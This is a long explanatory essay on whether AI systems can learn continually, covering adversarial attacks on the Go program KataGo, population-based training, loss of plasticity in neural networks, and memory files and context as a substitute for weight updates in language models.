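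The gift attack exploits a different kind of mistake, one that depends on superko, the rule against repeating an earlier position. Wu looked at the network's raw output for these positions and found that its predictions didn't change when he changed the superko rule. His best guess is that the network generalises too much. Superko makes no difference in well over 99.9% of positions, and the shape that the adversary builds is fairly common in real games, where a different order of moves usually makes it harmless. Nearly all the examples the network has seen therefore teach it the wrong answer for the rare cases where superko matters. The whole blunder takes only two or three moves, so search corrects it much more easily than it corrects a mistake about a ring.

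### Why beating the latest version is not enough

Self-play can also go in circles without becoming harder to exploit, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose a learner starts with rock and always trains to beat its latest version. It moves to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. An opponent who knows the current version can always win, even though each version beats the one before it every time and so appears to be an improvement.

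In game theory, a strategy's exploitability is how much worse it does against the best possible opponent than perfect play would. In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts as $+1$ and a loss as $-1$, always playing the same move has an exploitability of 1. The game's equilibrium is to choose each move with a probability of one third, which has an exploitability of 0. A learner that only ever beats its latest version never reaches this equilibrium.

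Go has a similar loop, in which amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. But Go players see the whole board and take turns, so a perfect player wouldn't need to randomise. If self-play gave the network accurate estimates for every position, search would find perfect play. The loop exists because the estimates are wrong for some positions that self-play rarely reaches.

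The nine-round experiment did not go round in circles either, because its victim still beat the earlier adversaries.

### Training against a population

The usual remedy for cycling is to train against many opponents. An early version is fictitious play, proposed by George Brown in 1951, in which each player chooses the best reply to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that these averages approach an equilibrium in any finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. Her proof covers only the averages, so the players' latest replies can still cycle forever.

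Rock-paper-scissors shows how slow this can be even in a game with three moves. Suppose a learner starts with rock and then plays the best reply to the average of its own past moves, switching only when another move does strictly better. It plays rock once, paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times and so on. At the ends of those streaks, the exploitability of its average is 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.21 and 0.16. Reaching 0.01 takes about 6,800 rounds.

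In a large game, nobody can list the strategies or calculate the best reply to a mixture of them. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, replace that calculation with training. The method keeps a set of trained players, has them all play one another, and uses the results to work out a good mixture. It then trains a new player to beat that mixture, adds it to the set, and repeats.

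If every new player were a perfect reply to an equilibrium mixture, PSRO would eventually reach an equilibrium of the full game, because a finite game has a finite number of strategies. Real training gives only approximate replies. When a run fails to find a winning strategy, there may not be one, or the run may have got stuck, as Tseng and colleagues suspect happened to several of their adversaries. The method also takes a lot of computation, because each new player requires a training run and a set of 100 players has 4,950 pairings to test.

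DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top tier of ranked play in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, trained in a league of this general kind. Its main players faced current and past opponents, and played more games against those they tended to lose to. Other players, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses in the main players or in the league as a whole. DeepMind trained 12 players at once, each on 32 of Google's AI chips for 44 days, and saved almost 900 versions of them. The league made cycling less likely, but there is no proof that it must end in unexploitable play.

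The nine-round Go experiment was roughly a league with one main player and one exploiter. Its adversary training averaged about 570 GPU-days per round. At that rate, finding a thousand kinds of ring attack one by one would take about 570,000 GPU-days, or 14 times the compute behind KataGo's May 2024 network. This estimate is rough, since some attacks would take less compute to find and one repair might block several. Tseng and colleagues name PSRO and DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego, as approaches that might discover ring attacks and train them away without human help, but they tested neither.

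Training against a wider range of opponents can also make ordinary play worse. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compared two ways of training a player for the card game Big 2. A player trained against its current self won 43.5% of games against the hardest of three scripted opponents. One trained against saved earlier versions of itself won 40.6%, and also did slightly worse against the other two. But these results only measure strength against three fixed opponents. Testing each player against an adversary trained to beat it might have reversed the ranking.

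Developers can instead choose opponents for their flaws. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that trains against a league of its own past versions and deliberately flawed players, some too aggressive and some too cautious. Designing the flawed players takes expert knowledge of poker, so, like Wu's handwritten Go positions, they can cover only the mistakes that someone thought to include.

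*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MADRID, a method that searches for a varied set of situations in which a trained football-playing program does badly. It divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position and keeps the worst failures it finds for each cell, so the search can't stop at one weakness. In Go, Wu's list of ring features could replace the grid. That would help with finding attacks, but the network would still have to generalise from them.

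### Adaptation or generalisation

The 2023 commenter thought the Go case was a failure of lifelong learning. Tseng and colleagues instead emphasise two gaps, in how efficiently defences generalise and in how diverse the training is. A developer could in principle close both before release, and the frozen program would then have no weakness left to repair.

A poster in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a forum thread about the attack, gave an optimistic version of this argument before the later repairs failed. Image classifiers seem to have endless weaknesses, since training one to handle a particular pattern of misleading noise leaves it vulnerable to slightly different noise. But the attacks on KataGo had each fallen into a clear category, such as passing too early or misjudging rings. A network might therefore learn the categories one at a time until no obvious ones were left. Its judgments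 would only need to be roughly right, because search could make up for the remaining errors.

The later results give this argument some support, since deep search weakened several of the new attacks. But other ring attacks still worked against deep search, and the gift attack added a category that wasn't on the list. Rings also turned out to be many categories for the networks rather than one.

The formula for the number of games helps to separate the two diagnoses. Better generalisation reduces $V$, because one lesson covers more kinds of ring, and greater sample efficiency reduces $n$. Updating the weights after release does not by itself change either number. It only lets the program learn from real defeats, which are the most harmful source of examples. If KataGo had kept training while people played it, with $n$ and $V$ unchanged, an attacker could have gone on winning with each kind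 of ring for thousands of games.

The nine-round victim's defeats suggest that generalisation is the more immediate obstacle in Go. But better generalisation wouldn't make adaptation unnecessary, because opponents could exploit any remaining weakness in a frozen program for as long as people use it. The two problems also overlap, because a player can recover after one or two defeats only by drawing a general lesson from them. What is missing could fairly be called "efficient lifelong learning", though the efficiency matters more than the continued learning.

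### Shin Jin-seo's three games

A match in Seoul in July 2026 shows how a human can adapt. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨* reports that Shin had five hours, while KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards and made each move within 20 seconds.

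Shin planned to avoid fighting and protect the lead. KataGo's second move of the first game, an unusual approach to one of Shin's corners, upset that plan, Son reports in the Korea JoongAng Daily. Shin thought the move might be a mistake of about one point, but said it made a month of preparation useless. He resigned after 245 moves.

Two days later KataGo opened on the same point, and Shin answered differently. According to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, he led the game into a long standard sequence that settled about a quarter of the board in 53 moves, which left KataGo fewer chances to complicate the game. He won by 4.5 points. In the third game KataGo opened elsewhere. Shin had a reply that had served him well in training, but after nearly two and a half minutes he chose a different move. He won by 11.5 points.

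A frozen program can still vary its openings, for instance by choosing at random between moves it rates about equally, so KataGo's new opening in game three isn't a sign that it had learned anything.

However, the match is weak evidence about how fast humans learn. If Shin had a 50% chance of winning each game, he would have won both of the last two a quarter of the time without adapting. According to The Korea Times, he said he couldn't say with confidence that he would consistently beat KataGo with a two-stone handicap. Without a handicap, he would have been a clear underdog.

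He also did not show that he had solved the problem that beat him. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *알파고보다 센 AI 잡은 ‘신’의 한 수…“변칙수 안 나와 다행”* quotes him after the second game as relieved to get a large standard opening, because he had expected another irregular move like the one in game one. He had steered away from the difficulty, which is a sensible way to win a match but is not the same as learning to handle it.

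His quick change of plan also depended on a lot of slow learning. He had studied KataGo for months, and in game two he used a sequence that AlphaGo had made popular in 2016 and that professionals had analysed for years. Between the games he mainly had to choose something different from what he already knew. A program with a record of its previous games could in principle do something similar without any change to its weights.

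Shin also won with ordinary good Go. Accounts of the games describe standard openings, secure territory and, in game two, a fight in the centre, which the Korea JoongAng Daily noted he had promised to avoid. None describes a ring attack. The known exploit against KataGo played no part in the result, and KataGo had no comparable exploit to use against Shin.

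## The view that a new learning algorithm is needed

Some prominent researchers think that continuing to train AI systems with today's methods would never produce a good lifelong learner, and that AI needs a different learning algorithm. The best known is Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who won the 2024 Turing Award as a founder of reinforcement learning. He and a former student, Khurram Javed, have started a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning.

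### A world larger than the agent

In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the two founders begin their argument with what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. An agent can therefore only approximate the world, and its best approximation suits the part it is in now. When it moves to another part, it has to learn again, so no amount of training before release could be enough.

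Go is a small world by comparison, but the argument still applies, because the adversary wins by steering the game into positions that self-play rarely reaches.

Developers could try to simulate more of the world in advance, as some self-driving car companies do. Javed argues that the engineers are then doing the learning, because they keep correcting the simulators to match real roads. Wu similarly did the learning for KataGo by writing ring positions for it. Javed doesn't object to simulators that an agent learns for itself, because the agent can correct them when their predictions fail.

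Sutton has another objection, specific to language models, which he explained to Patel in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* (2025). He argues that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen if it acts. If the user's reply is unexpected, the model doesn't adjust. It also has no goal in the world, so it has no basis for treating one answer as better than another. A reinforcement learner receives a continuous stream of sensations and rewards as it acts. It learns to predict that stream, and its predictions can be tested against what comes next.

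Patel, the interviewer, replied that developers already give language models goals by adding reinforcement learning, and that one such model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton treats mathematics as a special case, because a program can compute the consequences of a step in a proof but has to learn the consequences of an action in the physical world. Language models' more recent mathematical discoveries are therefore consistent with his view, though they show how much these models can do in mathematics.

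Patel also asked why a language model couldn't be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton agreed that it could in principle. In practice, he said, researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it, and methods that rely on computation overtake them. This is a claim about how researchers behave and doesn't show that the networks are unsuitable. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared human text to fossil fuel, which is finite but not a dead end. He expects language models to reach human-level general intelligence first and then build successors that learn from experience, as Sutton proposes.

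*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) takes a softer position on whether learning can start from human data. It predicts that new agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from experience, in one long stream instead of short conversations, with rewards based on measurements such as a user's heart rate or exam results. But one of its main examples, the mathematics program AlphaProof, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more through practice.

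### What Sutton's algorithm would do

OaK, short for "options and knowledge", is Sutton's proposal for a complete agent. The agent would invent features that describe its situation, such as "the cup is in my hand", and set itself the task of bringing about those that seem useful. For each task it would learn an option, which is a way of behaving plus a rule for when to stop. It would then learn to predict where each option leads and use those predictions to plan. It would judge which features were worth keeping by how well the plans work.

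Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the field had no examples of a system learning a model of its world and then planning with it. That goes too far, since DeepMind's MuZero did both in Go and chess. Javed narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the system discovered for itself.

Sutton's OaK architecture depends on a network that can keep learning, and he considers achieving this almost the most important step in his research plan. Javed says it requires a new algorithm, not just engineering. Cursor can keep updating its code-suggestion model because it collects large batches of data from many users. Most systems would instead have to learn from a single stream of data, and training a network on one example at a time damages what it already knows.

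Sutton calls this forgetting "totally curable". In his proposed cure, the system learns a separate step size for each weight, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives. It also keeps adding new units with random weights and tests whether they help.

The toy model with two weights shows why he needs both. It should output 2 for the input $(1,1)$ in task A and 3 for the input $(1,0)$ in task B. After training on A, both weights are 1. Training on B changes only $w_1$, so giving $w_1$ a smaller step size just delays the damage to A. If the model gains a unit that is active on B's input but not on A's, with an outgoing weight that starts at zero, then $w_1$ and the new weight share the required increase of 2 in proportion to their step sizes.

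| What changes during training on B | Answer on A (should be 2) | Answer on B (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ alone, at any step size | 4 | 3 |
| $w_1$ and the new unit, with equal step sizes | 3 | 3 |
| $w_1$ and the new unit, whose step size is 99 times larger | 2.02 | 3 |

The example supplies a perfect new unit and the right step sizes. A real system would have to find both from experience, which is the hard part. Javed says developers would need to train a new foundation model from scratch and could not just switch an existing one to the new method, because a network has to learn how to learn while it acquires its knowledge. Sutton hopes to put the pieces together in the next couple of years, so "totally curable" is still a prediction.

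### How a network loses the ability to learn

The Alberta group's strongest evidence against ordinary gradient descent is loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn new things. Three changes inside the network tend to accompany it.

Some units stop working during training. A typical unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. If training pushes the total below zero for every input, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its incoming weights then don't affect the loss, so gradient descent doesn't change them, and the unit may never recover.

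The weights also grow, so changing what the network does takes longer. Many training methods take steps of roughly fixed size, and a step of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by a tenth but a weight of 10 by only a thousandth.

Finally, the units that still work become more alike. The final layer of a network can only combine the outputs it receives, and a hundred nearly identical outputs are hardly more useful than one. Researchers measure this variety with the stable rank. They record a layer's outputs for many inputs and calculate the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how strongly the outputs vary in each independent direction. The stable rank is the smallest $k$ for which

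$$\frac{\sigma_1+\dots+\sigma_k}{\sigma_1+\dots+\sigma_q} > 0.99$$

where $q$ is the number of singular values. A layer with the values 10, 1, 0.05 and 0.05 has four units but a stable rank of 2.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, showed how serious the problem could become in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). Their first test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to create a long series of tasks, each requiring a network to tell two kinds of object apart. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 pictures and was tested on 200 others before moving on to the next pair. The tasks did not get harder, so a falling score meant the network was getting worse at learning.

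The networks scored up to 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear model, which has no hidden layers. Performance declined at every step size the researchers tried, though the step size affected when the decline began.

In the second test, a network learned to recognise five kinds of object in CIFAR-100, another image collection, then ten, and so on up to 100. It also kept training on the old kinds so that forgetting would not affect the result. At each stage, the researchers compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same pictures. Earlier learning helped at first but hurt after 40 kinds, and by the end the network that had learned in stages was 5% less accurate than the one trained from scratch.

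The third test used reinforcement learning to teach a simulated ant to walk. When the researchers changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps, a standard algorithm called PPO did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Even when the friction stayed the same, the ant improved for only about 3 million steps before its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every attempt. Most of the network's units had stopped responding.

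The steady-friction result matters for a learner in Go, where the rules never change. In reinforcement learning, the agent's behaviour determines what data it gets, so the data keeps shifting even in a fixed world. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the study, connects this with "primacy bias", in which what a reinforcement learner learns early can interfere with what it learns later.

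### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, uses ordinary gradient descent but also occasionally replaces the least useful unit in a layer with a new one. Backpropagation is the standard way of calculating the gradients.

To find that unit, it keeps a running score for every unit $i$:

$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

Here $h_i$ is the unit's output and $w_{ik}$ is its weight to unit $k$ in the next layer. A unit that outputs 0.5 through weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes $0.5 \times (|0.2| + |{-0.4}|) = 0.3$. A unit that always outputs zero contributes nothing, so its score falls over time.

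The replacement unit gets random incoming weights, like those of a new network, and outgoing weights of zero, so it has no immediate effect on the network's answers. It also starts with a score of zero, which would make it the next unit to be replaced, so the algorithm exempts it from replacement for a set number of updates. Replacement is rare. In the CIFAR-100 network, the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

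Continual backpropagation alone removed the loss of plasticity in the CIFAR-100 test and gave the best results on the long series of ImageNet tasks. The simulated ant also needed a slight penalty on large weights, because without it the results depended too heavily on the exact settings.

The algorithm is only the second half of Sutton's proposed solution, since it preserves the ability to learn but doesn't give each weight its own step size. It also doesn't directly address the weakness in Go. The victim in the nine-round experiment could still learn, since it quickly learned to beat each new adversary. Its problem was poor generalisation.

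### Whether large models have the problem

All these networks were small. Dohare and colleagues explained that a systematic study of large language models wasn't possible because it would take thousands of times the computation of a single training run, which already cost millions of dollars.

In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (May 2026), Andrew Lampinen argues that the field spent too long on problems that mattered less than they seemed. Developers train a language model on huge amounts of general text, then more selective material, then examples of good answers, and finally with reinforcement learning. This process wouldn't work if each stage badly damaged earlier knowledge or the ability to learn.

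One of Lampinen's explanations is that wider networks forget less because the weight changes needed for different tasks are closer to right angles. In the toy model, nothing is forgotten when these changes are exactly at right angles. Broad initial training also reduces forgetting, and it helps more as models get larger. Even when a network performs worse on an old task, its earlier layers often still hold the relevant information, and retraining the output layer can recover much of the skill.

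Lampinen adds that common techniques substantially reduce loss of plasticity. These include weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, and layer normalisation, which keeps a layer's outputs on a steady scale. Some researchers also think this loss of plasticity comes from artificial experiments in which one task stops abruptly and another begins.

Dohare and colleagues' own results partly support this. A penalty on large weights, which has much the same effect as weight decay, was enough to keep a network improving over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. In a test on handwritten digits, networks with 10,000 units per layer lost some plasticity, but less than smaller networks did. However, the CIFAR-100 network that fell behind already had weight decay and a form of normalisation. For the ant, the penalty made the weights too small for it to settle into a good way of walking.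 The ant's performance also collapsed on a steady floor, where the task never changed abruptly, so artificial boundaries can't explain that collapse.

The argument from language-model training also has a gap, because that training has only a few stages, and Dohare and colleagues say that plasticity loss may not appear over a small number of tasks. A model that learned from every working day for years would go through many more changes, and whether it would keep its plasticity is an open question. Still, large models are clearly less fragile than one would expect from the small networks.

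The evidence for this problem remains strongest in reinforcement learning. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) tested many remedies on agents that learn only from their current behaviour, as PPO does. Several remedies that had worked in other settings failed. The reliable ones were "regenerative" methods, which continually pull the network back towards the state of a newly initialised network.

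More recent work has looked for a deeper cause. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites one account, called spectral collapse, in which the loss has become flat in most directions by the time a new task begins, so gradient descent has little slope to follow. It also cites a 2025 workshop paper that relates the problem to both gradient noise and the shape of the loss. If these accounts are right, inactive units may be a symptom as much as a cause, and replacing them is only one possible treatment.

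FAME, a more recent reinforcement learning framework from the University of Alberta, uses two learners to address both forgetting and new learning. A fast learner works on the current task, while a "meta" learner combines knowledge from all the tasks so far and is trained explicitly to keep forgetting low. When a new task begins, the fast learner starts from the meta learner's knowledge only if that seems likely to help.

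Lampinen thinks the real gap is in cumulative learning. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the old ones better as a result. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks but don't learn a new field as efficiently as that experience should allow. Lampinen thinks combining existing techniques may close the gap, but closing it may also require removing the sharp division between what a model learns from its current input and what it learns in its weights.

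Christopher Kanan made a similar complaint about the field in 2022, in Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Challenging AI to Learn Better*. He said students copied earlier experiments and reported small gains on the same toy problem, when the aim should be to build a better learner. This criticism fits the Go evidence better than the focus on plasticity does.

### Coaching a model on the job

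In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel described spending more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts and choose clips for his show. He rated their work five out of ten. That would have been acceptable from a new employee, but the models never improved. His human editors became very good by noticing small things and working out what his audience liked.

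Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next a written account of what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the instructions became. A model loses what it has learned about Patel's taste when the session ends, and summaries don't fully solve the problem. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, would often undo an improvement it had worked out with him because the summary had left out the reason for it.

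He saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into these models and estimated a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn office work on the job as well as a person does. According to Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that the problem is easier than it looks.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that models and employees differ only in degree. People learn at work mainly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning can also do. Models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. Greenblatt thought ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough for the podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet made this easy to use.

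This is a good answer to the claim that today's methods can't work at all, but it leaves open whether steady improvement will bring them to human efficiency. Greenblatt himself expected AI to get around its inefficiency before it matched the best human learners, for instance by learning from far more data than any person could.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agrees with Patel that learning on the job is important. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), he told Patel that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. The superintelligence he has in mind would begin like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can go out and learn any profession.

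Sutskever's deeper complaint is that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He imagines two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He thinks the second will probably have the better career, and that today's models are like the first student, but more extreme. KataGo likewise generalised poorly from its practice against rings.

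One improvement Sutskever expects is wider use of value functions, which estimate how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, can learn from the mistake before the game ends. But Go programs already have a value function, and that is the part that fails in the ring attack. A value function can speed up learning only where its estimates are sound, and Sutskever thinks better generalisation is the more fundamental need.

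### Observation, action and a controller

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, blame how developers organise learning. A toddler with a new toy can switch freely between experimenting with it, watching another child and listening to an adult. In AI, engineers make the equivalent choices in advance. A language model learns from a large amount of text, then from rewards in a separate phase, and after release it learns "essentially *nothing*".

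Their proposed design has three parts. System A learns by observation, predicting what it will see or hear next. System B learns by acting and finding out what works. Trial and error takes a great many attempts, but System A can reduce the number by predicting the results of actions. System A can't easily separate cause from coincidence by observation alone, and System B can help by intervening and by seeking out more useful data.

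System M, the controller, determines which kind of learning happens when. It monitors simple signals such as prediction error and uncertainty rather than processing sights and sounds itself. Based on these signals, it connects or disconnects the other parts. It might send new experience to System A, store an episode in memory, or replay old episodes while the agent is at rest, much as the brain does in sleep.

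The unexpected capture of a ring would give such a controller a very strong signal. System M could respond by storing the game and practising similar positions. It would still need to determine which positions count as similar, which is again the problem of generalisation.

The researchers would keep System M fixed during an agent's life and design it by a process like evolution. A set of parameters $\phi$, comparable to genes, determines the controller and the starting state of A and B. The agent then lives and learns:

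$$(A_{i+1}, B_{i+1}) = \text{Update}(M, A_i, B_i, \text{environment})$$

At the end of a learner's life, a fitness measure scores how well it did, and an outer process adjusts $\phi$ to improve later generations. This takes an enormous amount of computation, because each lifetime supplies only one data point for the outer process, which may need millions of simulated lives.

Dupoux and colleagues disagree with Sutton about imitation. Sutton told Patel that imitation isn't a basic way animals learn, and that infants find out how to move and make sounds by trying. Dupoux and colleagues treat imitation as well documented in children and several other species, and as a good example of observation and action working together. To imitate, a child has to understand what someone else is doing and then find movements of its own that achieve it. They are closer on observation in general, since Sutton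 accepts that animals learn to predict events.

Dupoux and colleagues describe their design as a tentative blueprint. Existing methods provide fragments of it, such as algorithms that choose their own training examples or replay their most surprising experiences, but nobody has combined them into one system. Dupoux and colleagues propose testing such a system by comparing how many attempts it and a person need to learn a new video game. They think fully autonomous learning across a broad range of tasks is probably decades away. A system could learn to recover from new exploits in Go without being nearly that general.

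## The view that context and written memory are enough

Other researchers think a capable model may be a good lifelong learner without a new algorithm or any change to its weights. It already learns from what it reads, so it could learn from experience by reading a record of its own past. Developers would mainly have to give it longer inputs and better notes.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made this case in a July 2025 podcast interview (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2025). He said that a model absorbs information during a conversation without changing its weights, and that a conversation could in principle run to 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. He thought this would fill many of the gaps but not all, and he also mentioned training methods that update the weights. Reasoning, he said, had also once looked like a fundamental obstacle, until reinforcement learning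 overcame it. According to Transformer, his colleague Sholto Douglas went further and predicted that continual learning would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects scaling alone to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

In early 2026 Amodei told Patel that in-context learning was like human learning on the job, but a little weaker and shorter-term. A million tokens (words or pieces of words) would take a person days or weeks to read. He thought broad training plus in-context learning might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He also saw a good chance that a single model would learn on the job within a year or two.

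Amodei also claims that AI could transform the economy even if it never learned on the job. In the 2025 interview he imagined ten million Nobel-winning biologists who can't take in anything new, and said they would still make many breakthroughs. That may well be true, but it is an argument for doing without lifelong learning and doesn't show that context can supply it.

His best example is programming. Engineers rarely complain that Claude hasn't worked at their company for a year, because it can read the whole codebase at once. Patel answered that programming is unusual because a codebase is already a written memory of the work, and most jobs have nothing like it.

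### How earlier text changes what a frozen model does

A language model uses earlier text through an operation called attention. For each token $i$ it has read, the model computes a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, which are both lists of numbers. For the token it is working on, it computes a query $q$, compares the query with every key, and takes an average of the values:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

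Here $d$ is the length of a key and $a_i$ is the share of attention that token $i$ receives. The frozen weights determine how the model computes keys, values and queries, but the result also depends on the input text. If the input includes a sentence about an opponent's habits, the model can produce a different move with the same weights.

*Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) shows this in a simple form. It describes a classifier whose developers train it to learn from examples and then freeze it. When new categories arrive, the system stores a few labelled examples of each and puts the whole store into the input. It never changes the stored examples, so learning a new category can't overwrite an old one. But the store keeps growing, and once it is larger than the inputs used in training, the system may have to work from random samples of it.

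Language models also have trouble with long inputs. Patel told Amodei that people notice models getting worse at using very long inputs, and a toy calculation shows one way this could happen. Suppose one token matters, and its exponent in the formula is 8 higher than that of every other token. Among 1,000 other tokens, it gets 75% of the attention. Among 100,000 it gets 3%, and among a million only 0.3%. To get 75% among a million, it would need a gap of about 15, which a model could plausibly learn by training on long inputs. This fits Amodei's explanation that quality may drop when a company trains a model on short inputs and then sells it for long ones.

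He calls the rest an engineering problem, though it is a big one. The model stores the keys and values of everything it has read so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Suppose a model has 80 layers, each storing 8 keys and 8 values per token, and each key or value consists of 128 two-byte numbers. It would need about 330 kilobytes per token, so a million tokens would take about 330 gigabytes and Amodei's 100 million words more than 40 terabytes, all for one conversation. The model also has to go through this store for every token it writes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* notes that the work of reading the input grows with the square of its length, so an input ten times longer takes about a hundred times as many comparisons.

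The usual way around this is compaction. When the input is nearly full, the model summarizes it and continues from the summary, which reduces hours of work to a few thousand tokens. A good summary keeps the main decisions and unfinished tasks, but the model has to predict which details it will need later. Patel's trouble with Claude Code's summaries came from a wrong prediction. A method called Context-Folding trains the model to summarize more selectively. The model works on a subtask in a separate branch and brings back only a short summary, which cuts the active context to about a tenth of its size.

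### Notes, skill files and dreaming

A summary normally serves only the current task. Lessons that must last between sessions need external memory, which takes several forms. Chatbots often load a short profile of the user at the start of a conversation. Programming agents read a file of project instructions. Some systems keep a playbook, a list of strategies that the model revises after each task. Others keep skill files, which are folders of instructions that the model opens only when a task requires them. Retrieval software searches a large store and copies matching passages into the model's input.

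All of this leaves the model to decide what to keep. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) observes that Claude has to choose what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. One remedy is "dreaming", in which agents go back over recent work to pick out recurring mistakes and useful memories. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced it in May. In the company's product, the memories are ordinary files. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log of which session each memory came from and a way to roll back to an earlier version. Developers can also roll back weights by restoring a saved copy, but they then lose everything the model has learned since, whereas with files they can remove one bad memory and keep the rest.

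Anthropic's November study used the video game Pokémon Red, in which players collect badges as they progress, to test how well models choose what to write down. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) reports that after about 10,000 steps the older model, Sonnet 3.7, had written 413 files totaling nearly a million characters and won one badge. It once spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move in the game. Fable 5 wrote ten files totaling about 43,000 characters and won four badges. It recorded the strategies it had tried and the rules it had worked out, and left out anything it could read off the screen, such as its money. Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that each model was run only once, so the badge counts are weak evidence. Fable 5 is also a much better model in general and might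 have won more badges than Sonnet 3.7 even without notes.

A second test used some 350,000 internal documents from a software company that Anthropic had bought. Claude built a wiki from them over 128 sessions, and its score on 25 questions, using only the wiki, rose from 13% to 48% of the marking criteria. Plain search scored 53%, and search and the wiki together scored 61%. According to *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), the wiki gave no clear benefit on another task, where a single document usually held the answer.

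Douglas's forecast has less than a month left to come true. "Satisfying" is a loose standard, and frozen models now carry useful lessons from one session to the next. But IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明* reports that Anthropic still lists as open problems when to write a memory, how to keep it current and how to stop errors from building up. This suggests that Anthropic has not yet solved lifelong learning.

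### One lesson, from a lost game to a later one

Suppose a language model plays a long series of Go games against one opponent. In one game, the opponent passes, then attacks a group that looked safe, and the model loses. The model could write a note that this opponent always attacks after a pass, but several conditions must hold for the note to help it win a later game.

The model first has to find the lesson. The result of the game shows that it lost but not why, and the pass may have had nothing to do with the loss. A good learner would treat the pattern as a guess and check it in later games. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) reports that in a database-querying task, Sonnet 4.6 stored guesses it had never tested, while Opus 5 was the first model to complete the whole cycle of guessing and checking, and its files held rules it had checked.

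The wording of a note can also mislead the model. Suppose it writes "this opponent always attacks after a pass" after one game. One game is weak evidence for "always", and the model can easily drop "this opponent" when it later combines the note with others. It would then expect opponents in general to attack after a pass, and would defend when it should be taking territory.

The note also has to reach the model at the right time. If the software searches by the opponent's name, it won't find the note when the opponent has opened a new account. Loading the note at the start of every game avoids this, but 杨 reports that too much preloaded memory makes a model worse at following instructions. *ArcMemo* (2025) explains that when a system learns as it goes, its results depend on the order of its tasks, and lessons from one task aren't available to others running at the same time. If the model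 is playing fifty games at once, a note written after the first defeat comes too late for the other forty-nine.

Even a true note in the right place can do harm or fail to help. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes an irrelevant note about apples that Claude ignored but another model, Kimi K2.5, always brought up. The Go player's note warns of an attack but doesn't show where it will come or which move stops it, so a model that reads the board badly may lose anyway.

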